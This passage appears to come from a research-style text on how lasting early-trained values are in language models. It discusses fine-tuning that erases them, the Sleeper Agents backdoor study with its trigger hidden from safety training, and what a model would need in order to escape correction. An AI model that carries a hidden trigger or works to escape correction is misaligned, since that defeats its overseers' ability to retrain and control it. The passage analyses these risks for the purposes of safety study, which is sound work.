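A small number of later examples can change an early disposition if they contradict it, as happened with charter midtraining and with the Pythia models' pronoun bias. Unrelated data can also erase a value. Ordinary instruction tuning, for example, erased the concern for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had instilled. Wide basins offer limited protection, because Chen and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the most damaging direction and quickly destroys abilities.

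The planted behaviors that lasted in *Sleeper Agents* had a trigger that did not appear in safety training. A goal that guides a model's ordinary decisions would affect its answers throughout training, so the gradient could act on it. To escape correction, a model would need to form a long-term goal and understand its training before the opposing data arrived. Researchers built the *Sleeper Agents* behaviors, so those models are not evidence that a model would do this on its own. Late training can also replace early structure with a better solution, as in grokking, and developers control which data comes last.
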